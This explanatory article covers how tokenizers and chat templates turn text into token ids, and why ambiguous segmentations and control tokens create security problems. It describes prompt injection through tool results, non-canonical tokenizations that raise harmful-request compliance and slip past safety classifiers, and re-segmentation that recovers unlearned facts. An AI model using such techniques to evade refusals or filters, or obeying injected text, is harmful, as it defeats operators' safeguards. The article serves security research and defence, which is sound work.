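# Tokenizer Ambiguity and Control Tokens as a Security Problem for Language Model Input

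## How does text become the numbers a language model reads?

A large language model is a neural network that continues sequences of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The network handles each token only as a number, its token id. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into ids before the model runs and turns the model's output back into text afterwards.

The tokenizer matters for security because the model receives everything as one list of ids, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, and perhaps a web page that somebody else wrote. A few ids in that list mark where one of these parts ends and the next begins. Someone who can influence how the tokenizer turns text into ids may therefore be able to influence which parts of the input the model treats as instructions.

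### From a request to a single string

OpenAI documents the whole path for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with a short chat about the weather. The user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco, and the model responds with a request to call a tool, here a function that looks up the current weather. A model cannot run a tool itself, as Hugging Face's *Tool use* points out, so the application around it makes the call. The function returns a short record (sunny, 20 degrees), and the application sends the whole conversation back to the model for an answer.

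At this point the conversation is still a list of messages, each with a role, which names the sender, and content. In the request format of Hugging Face, a company whose open-source libraries much of the field uses, the weather record is one more message, with the role "tool" and a string as its content.

A chat model continues a flat sequence of tokens like any other language model, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses. It can't take a list of messages as input, so the structure of the chat has to be encoded in the sequence. The chat template, a small program shipped with the model, does this by writing the messages one after another with markers between them. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model can use entirely different markers, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* says templates were introduced because developers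 were writing separate formatting code for every model.

For the weather chat, the gpt-oss template produces six complete messages: a system message with the model's identity and the date, a developer message with the operator's instructions and the tool definitions, the user's question, the model's note that it needs the tool, its tool call, and the tool result. Then comes the opening of a seventh message, which the model is to complete. Without that opening a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. The last stretch looks like this:

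| Piece | Who supplies it | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a message | Template | 200006 |
| Name of the tool, and "assistant" as addressee | Template | Ordinary ids |
| Marker that introduces the channel | Template | 200005 |
| The word "commentary" (the channel for tool traffic) | Template | Ordinary ids |
| Marker between header and content | Template | 200008 |
| The record: sunny, 20 degrees | Weather service | Ordinary ids |
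| Marker that closes a message | Template | 200007 |
| Marker that opens the reply | Template | 200006 |
| The word "assistant" | Template | 173781 |

One of the nine rows comes from outside the operator's software. Across the whole rendered chat, 23 ids are reserved for structure and the rest stand for ordinary text. For example, another reply in the same documentation, "2 + 2 = 4.", becomes the ordinary ids 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The digit 2 is id 17 both times, and 220 is a lone space.

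Templates differ in where they put a tool result. The gpt-oss format gives it its own role, which ranks last in authority after system, developer, user and assistant. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 has no separate turn for tool results. Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes them as special user messages, and the template places them inside a user turn, where only a further pair of markers distinguishes a fetched document from something the user typed.

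### The stages before the merges

A chat is usually rendered as one string and passed to the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* describes a pipeline of four parts: a normaliser, a pre-tokeniser, a model that produces the ids (here byte-pair encoding), and a post-processor. The text is also matched against a separate table of added tokens, and any matches are extracted before byte-pair encoding is applied to the rest.

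The normaliser is an optional stage that rewrites characters. It may lowercase everything, trim spaces, or apply one of the Unicode normalisation forms, which give a single encoding to characters that can be stored in several ways. For example, an accented letter may be stored as one character or as a letter plus a combining accent. If a tokenizer has a normaliser, the later stages may receive text that differs from what the sender wrote.

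The table of added tokens maps strings to fixed ids. The template writes its markers as visible characters, and the tokenizer then uses this table to convert them into the reserved ids that the model reads. *fastokens 0.2.0*, an independent tokenizer library that reads Hugging Face's file format, implements this step by scanning the input for entries in the table and choosing the longest when several match at the same place. It emits the id of each match directly and passes only the text between matches to the normaliser and later steps. The scan has no information about who wrote the characters it matches.

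The order of these two stages can vary. In *fastokens* the table always comes first. Hugging Face's own library matches each entry against either the raw or the normalised text, depending on that entry's setting. By default, it matches tokens that a developer adds as special against the raw text and other added tokens against the normalised text. If a developer adds the word "yesterday" to a tokenizer that lowercases its input, "Yesterday" can match as well.

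Next, the pre-tokeniser cuts the remaining text into roughly word-sized pieces, and no token can span a cut. Many pre-tokenisers keep a space attached to the word after it, so "my" at the start of a text and "my" after a space are different pieces, as the examples in Hugging Face's *Components* show. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, connect this way of splitting numbers with poor arithmetic.

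### Byte-pair encoding

The algorithm that turns these pieces into tokens started out as a way to save disk space. *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (Gage, 1994) describes a program that finds the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes in a file, replaces every occurrence with a byte that the file does not use, and repeats. The string ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD when X replaces AB, then XYYD when Y replaces XC. Since a new symbol can be part of a later pair, short codes soon stand for long strings. For example, ten rounds of replacement shrink a run of 1,024 identical bytes to one.

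Two decades later, machine translation had a vocabulary problem. Neural translation systems knew 30,000 to 50,000 words and had no good way to handle the rest, such as names or German compounds. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, kept Gage's loop but changed its purpose. Their version merges characters and character sequences inside words, and what they keep is the list of merges, which becomes a vocabulary of subword pieces. Training goes as follows:

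1. Put every single character into the vocabulary, and write each word of the training text as a sequence of characters.
2. Count all adjacent pairs, weighting each word by how often it occurs.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token, add the token to the vocabulary, write the merge at the end of an ordered list, and replace the pair wherever it occurs.
4. Go back to step 2 until the vocabulary has the desired size.

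The final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges, and the designer only has to choose the number of merges.

For example, a toy corpus of ten words might contain "low" five times, "lower" three times, and "lore" and "ewer" once each. The starting vocabulary is the letters l, o, w, e, and r.

| Merge | Count of the pair | New token | "lower" now consists of |
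|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | l, o, w, e, r |
| l + o | 9 | lo | lo, w, e, r |
| lo + w | 8 | low | low, e, r |
| e + r | 4 | er | low, er |
| low + er | 3 | lower | lower |

Four merges give a vocabulary of nine tokens. Numbered in order of arrival from 0, l is id 0 and "lower" is id 8.

To encode new text, the tokenizer splits each piece into characters and applies the merges in the order training found them, without any further counting. The lowercase word "lower" goes through the steps in the last column of the table and becomes the single id 8. The letters of "role" all appear in "lower", but none of its adjacent pairs is on the merge list, so it stays as four tokens (4, 1, 0, 3). In Sennrich and colleagues' example, "lower" ends as two tokens because their toy dictionary does not contain the word and training never joins its halves.

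Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, define a tokenization of a string $x$ over a vocabulary $V$ as any sequence of tokens $(v_1, \dots, v_m)$ from $V$ whose concatenation is $x$. They define the canonical tokenization as the one the tokenizer produces by applying its merge rules in training order until none applies. This procedure is deterministic, so the same text always gives the same ids. But the intermediate tokens "low" and "er" remain in the vocabulary after the fourth merge, so "lower" can be represented either by that pair or by the single token with id 8.

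The toy tokenizer fails on "slower" because its vocabulary has no "s". Real tokenizers would have the same problem with rare scripts and emoji if they started from characters, because Unicode has more than 130,000 of them. Most current tokenizers start from bytes instead. Computers store all text as bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary with one token for each value can represent any input, one byte at a time if necessary. Hugging Face credits OpenAI's GPT-2 with introducing this technique. Qwen's tokenizer also uses it, so it has no "unknown" token. The drawback for defenders is that a byte-level tokenizer never rejects input, and assigns ids even to invisible characters and malformed fragments.

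### From ids to vectors

In the last step, after the merges, a post-processor may add more control tokens to the list of ids, such as one that marks the beginning of the sequence. Chat templates usually include these tokens already, and Hugging Face warns that adding them twice can hurt performance.

The model first looks up each token id in a table. This table, the embedding matrix $W$, is part of the model's parameters and has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. For the ids $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the model fetches the rows $W[t_1], \dots, W[t_n]$, and all later computation starts from them. In the translation networks of Sennrich and colleagues, each row had 620 numbers. Training sets these numbers, and the lookup doesn't use a token's spelling. In the toy vocabulary, the model fetches one row for id 8 and two different rows for "low" followed by "er", so any resemblance between the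 two inputs has to come from what the model learned. The model fetches the same row for a given id however that id got into the list.

### Control tokens and control characters

A control token is a vocabulary entry that stands for structure instead of text. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 come from byte-pair encoding. The other three are control tokens that mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn. Templates for agents need more control tokens. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, examined the templates of five recent open-weight models and found between 4 and 13 in each.

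These tokens get their function from training, not from the network's design. Developers train the model on many chats in the template's format, and it learns that the text after a certain id comes from the user or from a tool. It also learns to produce control tokens. In gpt-oss's output, id 200012 marks a tool call and id 200002 marks the end of the answer. The serving engine, the software that receives requests and runs the model, should stop generating after either one.

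Control characters are older than control tokens and have nothing to do with language models. They instruct a terminal or printer to do something other than print a symbol. Familiar examples are backspace and escape, characters 8 and 27 in the ASCII standard. A byte-level tokenizer treats them as ordinary content with ordinary ids. The similar names make control characters and control tokens easy to confuse. Many programs already remove control characters from their input, but this doesn't remove the markers for control tokens, which consist of printable characters such as letters and brackets.

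### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker chooses the text and the operator's tokenizer converts it to ids. Yang and colleagues specify that the attacker writes one message, or a document that a search step or a tool places into a message, and cannot submit ids. The template and its markers are public, since an open-weight model ships with both. In their notation, $E$ is the encoder and $C$ is the set of reserved ids that the template uses. The structure of the chat is safe if, for every string $t$ the attacker could choose, $E(t)$ contains no member of $C$.

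The assumption excludes some real deployments and some published attacks. If a service accepts lists of ids from its callers, they make the choice that the threat model reserves for the operator, and no tokenizer can protect the service. Geh and colleagues leave the text of a request unchanged and search for a harmful way to split it into tokens. An attacker can use such a split directly only where the interface accepts ids.

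The general attack in the threat model is prompt injection, in which the model follows untrusted text as an instruction. Suppose the weather service returns the temperature followed by an instruction to recommend a particular umbrella shop. The operator wanted the model to treat the record as data. If the reply recommends the shop, the injection has worked using plain wording and no control tokens.

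Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues hid an instruction in the material for three routine language tasks, with 296 items in total, and counted a success whenever the output contained the requested string. With a system message that only described the task, the plainly worded instruction succeeded in 62.5 percent of cases, averaged over the five models. Adding a sentence to the system message with the instruction to treat the user message as data reduced the rate to 4.1 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and to zero on Ministral-3-8B, but stopped no attacks on GPT-OSS-20B.

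## Why can one string have many token sequences, and when does that happen in practice?

In the toy vocabulary, "lower" can be the single id 8 or id 6 ("low") followed by id 7 ("er"). *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this with two functions, an encoder $\tau$ that maps a string to a token sequence and a decoder $\kappa$ that maps a token sequence to a string. Encoding a string and decoding the result always returns the original string, but decoding a token sequence and encoding the result may return different tokens.

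In this notation, the canonical tokenization of a string $x$ is $\tau(x)$, and any other sequence that decodes to $x$ is non-canonical. A sequence $\delta$ is therefore canonical exactly when decoding it and encoding the result gives back the same sequence, so that $\tau(\kappa(\delta)) = \delta$. The pair 6, 7 is non-canonical because it decodes to "lower", which encodes to 8.

The canonical sequence is often but not always the shortest, because the tokenizer applies merges in the order it learned them and doesn't look for long pieces. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "Th" and "inging", which would cover "Thinging" in two tokens, but its tokenizer produces "T", "hing" and "ing".

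### Counting the sequences

Let $N(i)$ be the number of token sequences that spell exactly the first $i$ characters of a string. Every such sequence has a last token $t$, and the tokens before it spell the first $i - |t|$ characters. Adding up over the possible last tokens gives

$$N(0) = 1, \qquad N(i) = \sum_{t \in V \text{ ending at } i} N(i - |t|).$$

For "lower" in the toy vocabulary:

| Position | Text so far | Tokens that end here | Sequences |
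|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | | 1 |
| 1 | l | l | 1 |
| 2 | lo | o, lo | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | low | w, low | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | lowe | e | 3 |
| 5 | lower | r, er, lower | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |

A five-letter word has four gaps between letters, and a segmentation can either cut or not cut at each gap, so there are at most $2^4 = 16$ segmentations. Nine of these contain a piece, such as "ow" or "we", that isn't in the toy vocabulary.

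The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the string. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" under the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The five gaps between the word's letters allow only 32, and the rest presumably arise because Llama 2's tokenizer puts a space in front of the text. The paper's abstract has more than $10^{267}$ tokenizations.

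There are too many of these sequences to list, but a multi-valued decision diagram can store them all. It has one node for each position in the string and one arrow for each token that fits, running from where the token starts to where it ends. Every path from the first node to the last is one tokenization. To build the diagram, a program starts at the first position, draws an arrow for every token that the remaining text begins with, and repeats this step at each position an arrow reaches. It saves the result for each position to avoid repeating work.

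The diagram for "lower" has six nodes and nine arrows, while the seven sequences written out in full contain 22 tokens. The saving is much larger for long strings. Tokens have a maximum length, so the number of arrows grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The recurrence above takes one addition per arrow.

Scoring the sequences with a language model is much harder than counting them. The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so two paths that meet at a node can't share the rest of the calculation. Geh and colleagues proved that deciding whether any tokenization of a string exceeds a given probability is NP-complete, so no one knows an efficient method, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

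### Where non-canonical sequences come from

A tokenizer returns the canonical sequence when it encodes a whole string, but a program that encodes the string in pieces and joins the results may get a different sequence. For example, if it encodes "low" and "er" separately, the model receives tokens 6 and 7 instead of token 8.

Agents create such seams whenever a tool writes into the model's text. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, examined 1,301 solutions to school maths problems in which a calculator fills in intermediate results. They encoded each solution once as a whole and once in segments, and the tokens differed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. In every case, the joint encoding merged an equals sign at the end of the model's segment with a dot or minus sign at the start of the result. Most seams don't change the tokens, probably because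 the pre-tokeniser would have split the text there anyway. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) notes that placing a control token at the seam prevents the problem, because control tokens don't merge with their neighbours.

Truncating text in the middle of a word has a similar effect. The toy tokenizer encodes "lowe" as 6, 3. If a model then adds "r", the sequence becomes 6, 3, 4, which is also a non-canonical way to write "lower". Removing whole tokens from the end is safer, since Vieira and colleagues proved that every prefix of a canonical BPE sequence is canonical.

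A byte-level tokenizer may split a single character across several tokens. A cut between those tokens leaves bytes that aren't valid text, so the decoder prints a replacement character and the original bytes are lost. Dong and Qin found three model outputs that a length limit had cut this way. Comparing the decoded strings did not reveal the damage because both contained the same replacement character.

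Which token sequence is "canonical" also depends on the program that does the encoding. Hugging Face offers slow and fast versions of many tokenizers, and *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a discussion thread on its site, documents a case where the two produce different tokens for Mistral-Nemo, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The test string is a few words joined by dots, such as ".NOT" and ".RELEASE". The fast version encodes it as four tokens and the slow version as eleven, because the slow version uses an older pattern to split text into pieces before the merges.

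*Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* describes the same kind of problem in a tokenizer file published by Mistral AI. The file's pattern for splitting text did not match the company's own tokenizer library, and Mistral AI noticed a discrepancy in less than 1 percent of tokens. Developers who had fine-tuned Mistral-Small-3.1 with that file had trained it on some sequences that the library would not produce, and Mistral AI warned them of slower convergence and possibly weaker results.

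Language models also generate non-canonical sequences. They generate one token at a time, and the output layer gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, however small. In canonically tokenized training text, "er" never follows "low" inside a word, but a model trained only on that text can still sample the pair.

Sometimes a non-canonical sequence is more likely than the canonical one. Google's Gemma tokenizer splits "tongueless" into pieces ending in "uel" and "ess". Geh and colleagues found that the model assigned about 47 percent of the string's probability to this canonical sequence and about 52 percent to "tongue" plus "less".

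Some developers vary the segmentation during training to make the model robust to noisy input. Subword regularization samples among the possible segmentations of each training text. BPE-dropout skips merge rules at random when it encodes a word. If it skips the rule that joins "low" and "er", the model sees tokens 6 and 7 in that example and token 8 in others. Dong and Qin note that the original papers on both methods reported gains. At inference the tokenizer applies every merge again, but a model trained with BPE-dropout should give non-canonical sequences more probability than a model that never saw one.

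### How often models write them

Steganography hides a message in generated text, and a watermark marks the text as machine-made. Many of these schemes work only if the receiver recovers the sender's exact tokens, so researchers in this field have measured how often retokenization changes them. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, let three models continue short openings of web texts and generated 1,000 texts for each model and length. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Then they decoded each text, encoded it again and compared the two sequences. For two of the models, the results were:

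| Tokens generated | Llama 2 7B, texts changed | Llama 2 7B, tokens changed | Qwen2.5-7B, texts changed | Qwen2.5-7B, tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 0.176% | 8.7% | 0.558% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 0.215% | 18.1% | 0.349% |
| 200 | 33.6% | 0.228% | 39.4% | 0.400% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 0.223% | 66.4% | 0.467% |

The rate per text is much higher than the rate per token because a text changes if any of its tokens changes. If each of $n$ tokens changes independently with probability $q$, a text changes with probability $1 - (1 - q)^n$, so a rate per text is hard to interpret without the length of the text. With $q = 0.00228$ and $n = 200$, the formula gives 37 percent, close to the 33.6 percent that Yan and Murawaki measured. The measured rate is slightly lower, as expected if changed tokens come in groups.

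The Llama 2 figures include cases caused by dropped control tokens as well as alternative splits. The model emitted tokens marking the start and end of a text, and the decoder was set to drop them, so encoding the text again could not reproduce the original sequence.

Yan and Murawaki also ran the round trip after every new token. Of the Qwen2.5 tokens that broke it when they appeared, 88 percent caused no difference in the finished text, compared with 9 percent for Llama 2. Qwen2.5 wrote Chinese in this experiment, and many of its tokens hold only part of a character, so the text is malformed until the next token supplies the rest. These temporary failures are consistent with the proof that every prefix of a canonical sequence is canonical, which implies that a sequence that has become non-canonical never recovers. A monitor that checks a stream token by token would raise many false alarms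 on Chinese text.

Dong and Qin found much lower rates. They had four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, answer addition and school maths problems, and collected 2,048 outputs per model in each of three settings. The highest rate was for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the school problems with the chat template, where re-encoding changed 5.2 percent of outputs. No other model exceeded 0.39 percent in any setting, and Qwen3-8B had one changed output across all three. At most 0.08 percent of tokens changed in any setting. In 201 of the 274 places where the sequences differed, the encoder merged tokens that the model had written separately. It moved a boundary in 65 and split a token in 8.

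Several differences between the two experiments would tend to lower Dong and Qin's rates. They sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability, which excludes the long tail where unusual continuations are most likely to be. Their outputs were maths answers of at most 200 tokens, not open-ended web text. They also left out outputs that ended inside a character, and three in which Llama had spelled a control token's marker in ordinary tokens, which the encoder then turned into the reserved id. Length can explain part of the gap in changed outputs but hardly any of the gap in changed tokens, since Yan and Murawaki's token rates show no clear trend with length. Neither experiment varied the sampling cut-off or compared web text with maths answers under the same settings, so we don't know how much each of those two factors contributes. The model clearly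 matters too, because Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-8B gave different results under the same settings and with the same vocabulary.

Language is another factor. A large majority of the non-canonical sequences in Geh and colleagues' samples were not English, and many contained code or non-Latin scripts.

Commercial models also produce the same text with different token sequences. Users often can't see the tokens, but they can see how many they pay for. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, sent each prompt 100 times to hosted GPT, Claude and Gemini models and to two open-weight models, and looked for identical answers with different token counts. With German text, every model except Gemini produced such answers in at least one of three tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, wrote the same German sentence once with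 26 tokens and once with 28, a price difference of 7.7 percent. The largest differences reached 15 percent. For one GPT model, at least 7 percent of prompts in Turkish and Swahili led to identical answers at different prices. The method can't detect different sequences of equal length, so these figures are lower bounds.

Chatzi and colleagues also found that once a GPT model had written a word with a non-canonical token sequence, it usually used the same sequence for that word later in the text. Changed tokens are therefore not independent, and a long document that repeats one rare name may contain many of them.

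The sampler can prevent all this during generation by excluding, at each step, every token that would make the sequence so far non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues call this canonical generation, and in their experiments it matched ordinary generation in quality and speed. Some watermarking schemes already include a similar check, such as the one in *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026), which runs while the model writes.

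### Phantom edits

A model asked to change a word may also return the same word in different tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around 5 percent of the content words in news articles and instructed open-weight models to replace only those words. Each of the more than 11,000 trials had three possible outcomes: a new word, the same word with the same ids, or the same word with different ids. Ayoobi and colleagues call the last outcome a phantom edit. For example, a model replaced the single token "HIV" with the two tokens "H" and "IV".

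The paper's explanation is that the model treats the new ids as a successful replacement, although the text is the same. But in a closer look at Gemma3-4B, 72.2 percent of phantom edits replaced one token with one other token, mostly swapping a word with a leading space for the same word without it. Those two tokens spell different strings that match only after a program normalises the spaces, so by the definition above they are not two tokenizations of one string. The brackets may cause some of these cases, since a word directly after a bracket has no leading space, while the same word in running text does.

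About 22 percent of Gemma3-4B's phantom edits changed the number of tokens, and nearly all of these were splits. They are better evidence of real ambiguity, though some also involve spaces or line breaks.

Ayoobi and colleagues then blocked the token ids that had produced phantom edits and ran the task again. The rate of phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5 percent, and most models also left fewer words unchanged, so the models could often find a replacement. The result is weaker evidence about the cause, because blocking a word's tokens pushes a model towards a different word whatever the reason for the original failure.

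### Passing token ids through unchanged

People who train agents with reinforcement learning have worked hardest to avoid retokenization. The model generates a response, a program scores it, and the trainer adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. If the software stores only text, the trainer has to encode it again and may adjust the wrong tokens. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of the serving engine vLLM by the team behind Microsoft's Agent Lightning framework, gives the example of a model that generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", which the trainer's tokenizer then encodes as "HAV" and "ING".

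The post lists two more causes of such drift, both of which usually change the text itself. One is that software parses a tool call into a data structure and later writes it back out, often with different spacing. The other is that the generating and training programs use different chat templates. When Dong and Qin wrote nine tool calls back out with reordered fields or tighter spacing, the text changed in all nine.

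Hugging Face's remedy is one rule: "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The program keeps the ids of the whole conversation in a list and only ever adds to the end. It still decodes the model's output to see whether there is a tool call, but it doesn't put the decoded text back into the prompt. When the tool returns a result, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Render a short dummy conversation that ends in a tool call, and encode it.
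2. Render the same conversation with the tool's result added, and encode that.
3. Remove the first list of ids from the start of the second.
4. Append the remaining ids, which contain the result and the markers around it, to the real conversation.

This works only if adding a tool result leaves everything before it unchanged. Hugging Face tested templates from 19 model families, and 18 met this condition. Qwen3's template failed because it writes an empty reasoning block only in the last assistant message, so the block disappears once a tool result follows.

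Engineers call this design token-in, token-out because the serving engine both accepts and returns token ids. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, which describes the training framework Miles, requires each turn's prompt and response, taken together, to be an exact prefix of the next turn's prompt. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token ids of both the prompt and the response through the interface that chat applications use.

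Miles also checks the stored ids against a fresh rendering of the whole conversation. Comparing the ids directly would report every harmless difference in segmentation, so Miles splits both sequences at the control tokens that separate messages. It requires those tokens to match exactly but compares only the decoded text between them, and it tolerates small differences in the model's own messages.

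In Miles, the server keeps the list of token ids and encodes each new message itself, so a tool can supply only text. An endpoint that accepts ids from outside callers lets them choose how text is split into tokens. A caller can send any of the seven sequences for "lower". With a real model, an unusual split can reduce accuracy or get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

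## What does a model do with a segmentation it was not trained on?

Instruction-tuned models understand most text that is split into unusual tokens, even though a model trained only on canonical tokenizations could treat "low" followed by "er" as unrelated to the single token "lower". However, their refusals are less reliable than their comprehension.

### How much the model still understands

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which have had further training on requests paired with good responses, on 20 English benchmarks. They encoded each question in three ways: with its canonical tokens, with those tokens split at random into smaller ones, and with one token per character. None of the models had extra training for the non-canonical encodings. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept on average.

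| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Results varied widely around these averages. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, random splits lowered Qwen-2.5's score by only 1.8 percentage points but lowered OLMo-2's from 77.0 to 39.6 percent. Finer splits generally lowered scores more. All three models were less affected on questions that called for a written answer than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the models write in canonical tokens even after unusual input, so a longer answer soon gives them normally tokenized text to build on.

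Results in other languages are worse. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran six benchmarks in 27 languages. Random segmentation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 23.8 percent on average, about twice its loss in the English tests, though the benchmarks and the way of drawing segmentations also differed. Qwen3-8B's score fell by 11.4 percent and Gemma-3-12B's by 9.9 percent. Scores tended to fall more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many tokens per word. On one benchmark, most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only alternative segmentations within 5 percent of the canonical length, so the extra length of the input isn't the main cause.

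Sometimes another segmentation works better than the canonical one. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent when Zheng and colleagues grouped digits from the right instead of the left, so that the groups matched thousands and millions. Using one token per character raised the same model's accuracy from 66.5 to 73.5 percent at counting letters and from 68.6 to 82.9 percent at picking the right description of a piece of code. Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because spelling or digit position matters in them, so the gains probably don't extend to most other tasks.

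### Why instruction tuning matters

Base models, which have had only pre-training, handle such input badly. Zheng and colleagues gave two of them requests split into one token per character. The output was full of doubled letters and invented words, although it sometimes stayed on topic. At best, 32 percent of the words appeared in a list of the 10,000 most common English words. The output became fluent after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning.

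To find out which part of that stage matters, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model on different versions of the data and measured the same share of common words:

| Training data | Common words in the output |
|---|---|
| Requests and responses in a chat template | 78.6% |
| Requests and responses joined without a template | 7.0% |
| Responses cut in two, with the halves placed in the template | 18.1% |

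Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked in place of the chat template. The model apparently has to learn that a request and its response are separate turns with a marked boundary between them.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that base and instruction-tuned models both recognise re-segmented words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues text in the style it finds, so it produces misspellings of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to respond fluently to a badly written request. Two small tests of Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. In the first, the base model correctly repeated a re-segmented word 90.8 percent of the time and the tuned model 92.0 percent. In the second, the models were shown a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and had to pick the misspelled one. They scored 48.2 and 55.8 percent, close to guessing.

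Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through training. They compared the model's internal states at the end of a prompt when it was split into canonical tokens and when it was split into other tokens. During pre-training, the average difference shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. Prompts with typing errors showed the same pattern, which fits the misspelling account. The model's success on programming problems split into non-canonical tokens rose slowly during pre-training and jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Its success with canonical prompts also jumped at fine-tuning, so part of the gain came from better programming.

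### Re-segmented and respelled text

Re-segmented text is the same string split into different tokens, such as "lower" sent to the toy model as 6, 7. Respelled text is a different string that a reader can still understand, such as "lowre". The toy tokenizer encodes "lowre" as 6, 4, 3, which is that string's canonical tokenization.

The difference between re-segmenting and respelling determines who can mount an attack. Re-segmenting requires control over the token ids, so an attacker can't do it through an interface that accepts only text. Respelling works through any text box, and retokenization doesn't undo it.

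This limit also applies to researchers who test models for weaknesses. Many of their tools search for harmful sequences of token ids, but a hosted model usually accepts only strings, so a sequence is useful only if its text encodes back to the same ids. According to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for such tests, earlier tools encoded the attacker's text separately and missed merges with the surrounding text. Correcting this and other tokenization errors raised attack success by up to 28 percent on some models.

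### Harmful requests in unusual tokens

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues searched for segmentations of harmful requests that made a helpful response more likely. They used three public sets of requests and three small models, and generated 32 responses to each request. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that did not refuse and were relevant to the request. The table gives the average score with canonical tokens and then with the segmentation they found.

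| Requests | Llama 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | OLMo 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | .023 → .275 | .020 → .150 | .015 → .214 |
| Malicious | .176 → .517 | .042 → .104 | .036 → .238 |
| Masterkey | .272 → .451 | .219 → .290 | .231 → .370 |

All nine scores rose, but by different amounts. On AdvBench, re-segmenting worked better against Llama 3 than three established attacks that change the text, the best of which scored .073. The best text-based attack scored much higher on the other two models, with .429 on Gemma 2 and .447 on OLMo 2. A targeted search wasn't always necessary. When Geh and colleagues drew segmentations at random for one request, the canonical one tended to get the lowest score.

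Many services put a separate safety classifier in front of the chat model. Geh and colleagues tested two such classifiers on the segmentations they had found for the chat models. Llama Guard missed 16.2 percent of the AdvBench requests in these segmentations and 3.3 percent in canonical form. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, but it is a poor test of segmentation because it already missed more than half of the requests in canonical form.

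The method requires access to the model's output probabilities and control over its input ids, so it applies mainly to open-weight models that people run themselves.

### Edited and unlearned facts

Unusual tokens can also bring back facts that a developer has tried to change or remove. Model editing replaces one fact by adjusting selected parameters, and unlearning tries to remove a fact. Both need much less computation than retraining the model, and a developer might use them to remove personal data from a model before releasing it.

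*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) applied six editing and unlearning methods to five open-weight models with 8 or 13 billion parameters. It used only facts that each model knew beforehand and, after the editing or unlearning, asked about each one in 30 random non-canonical segmentations. On average, the old answer came back in 38.6 percent of cases, with a range of about 20 to 59 percent across combinations of model, method and dataset.

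Even an unedited model does not recall a fact under every segmentation, so these rates need a baseline. For one editing method on Llama 3, Baser and colleagues report that 70.1 percent of the non-canonical segmentations produced the original answer before the edit and 43.8 percent still did afterwards, a relative drop of little more than a third.

One attack on this weakness needs no access to the original model. For 74.5 percent of the changed facts, the original answer was among the attack's five most frequent candidates. The attacker has to choose token ids and read the model's internal activations, which anyone can do with downloaded weights. A developer who checks a deletion only with ordinary prompts would miss the problem.

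### Respelled requests

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) studied changes such as random capitals, digits in place of letters, and spaces inside words. These changes can break a dangerous word into fragments while leaving it readable. The experiments covered models from five families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

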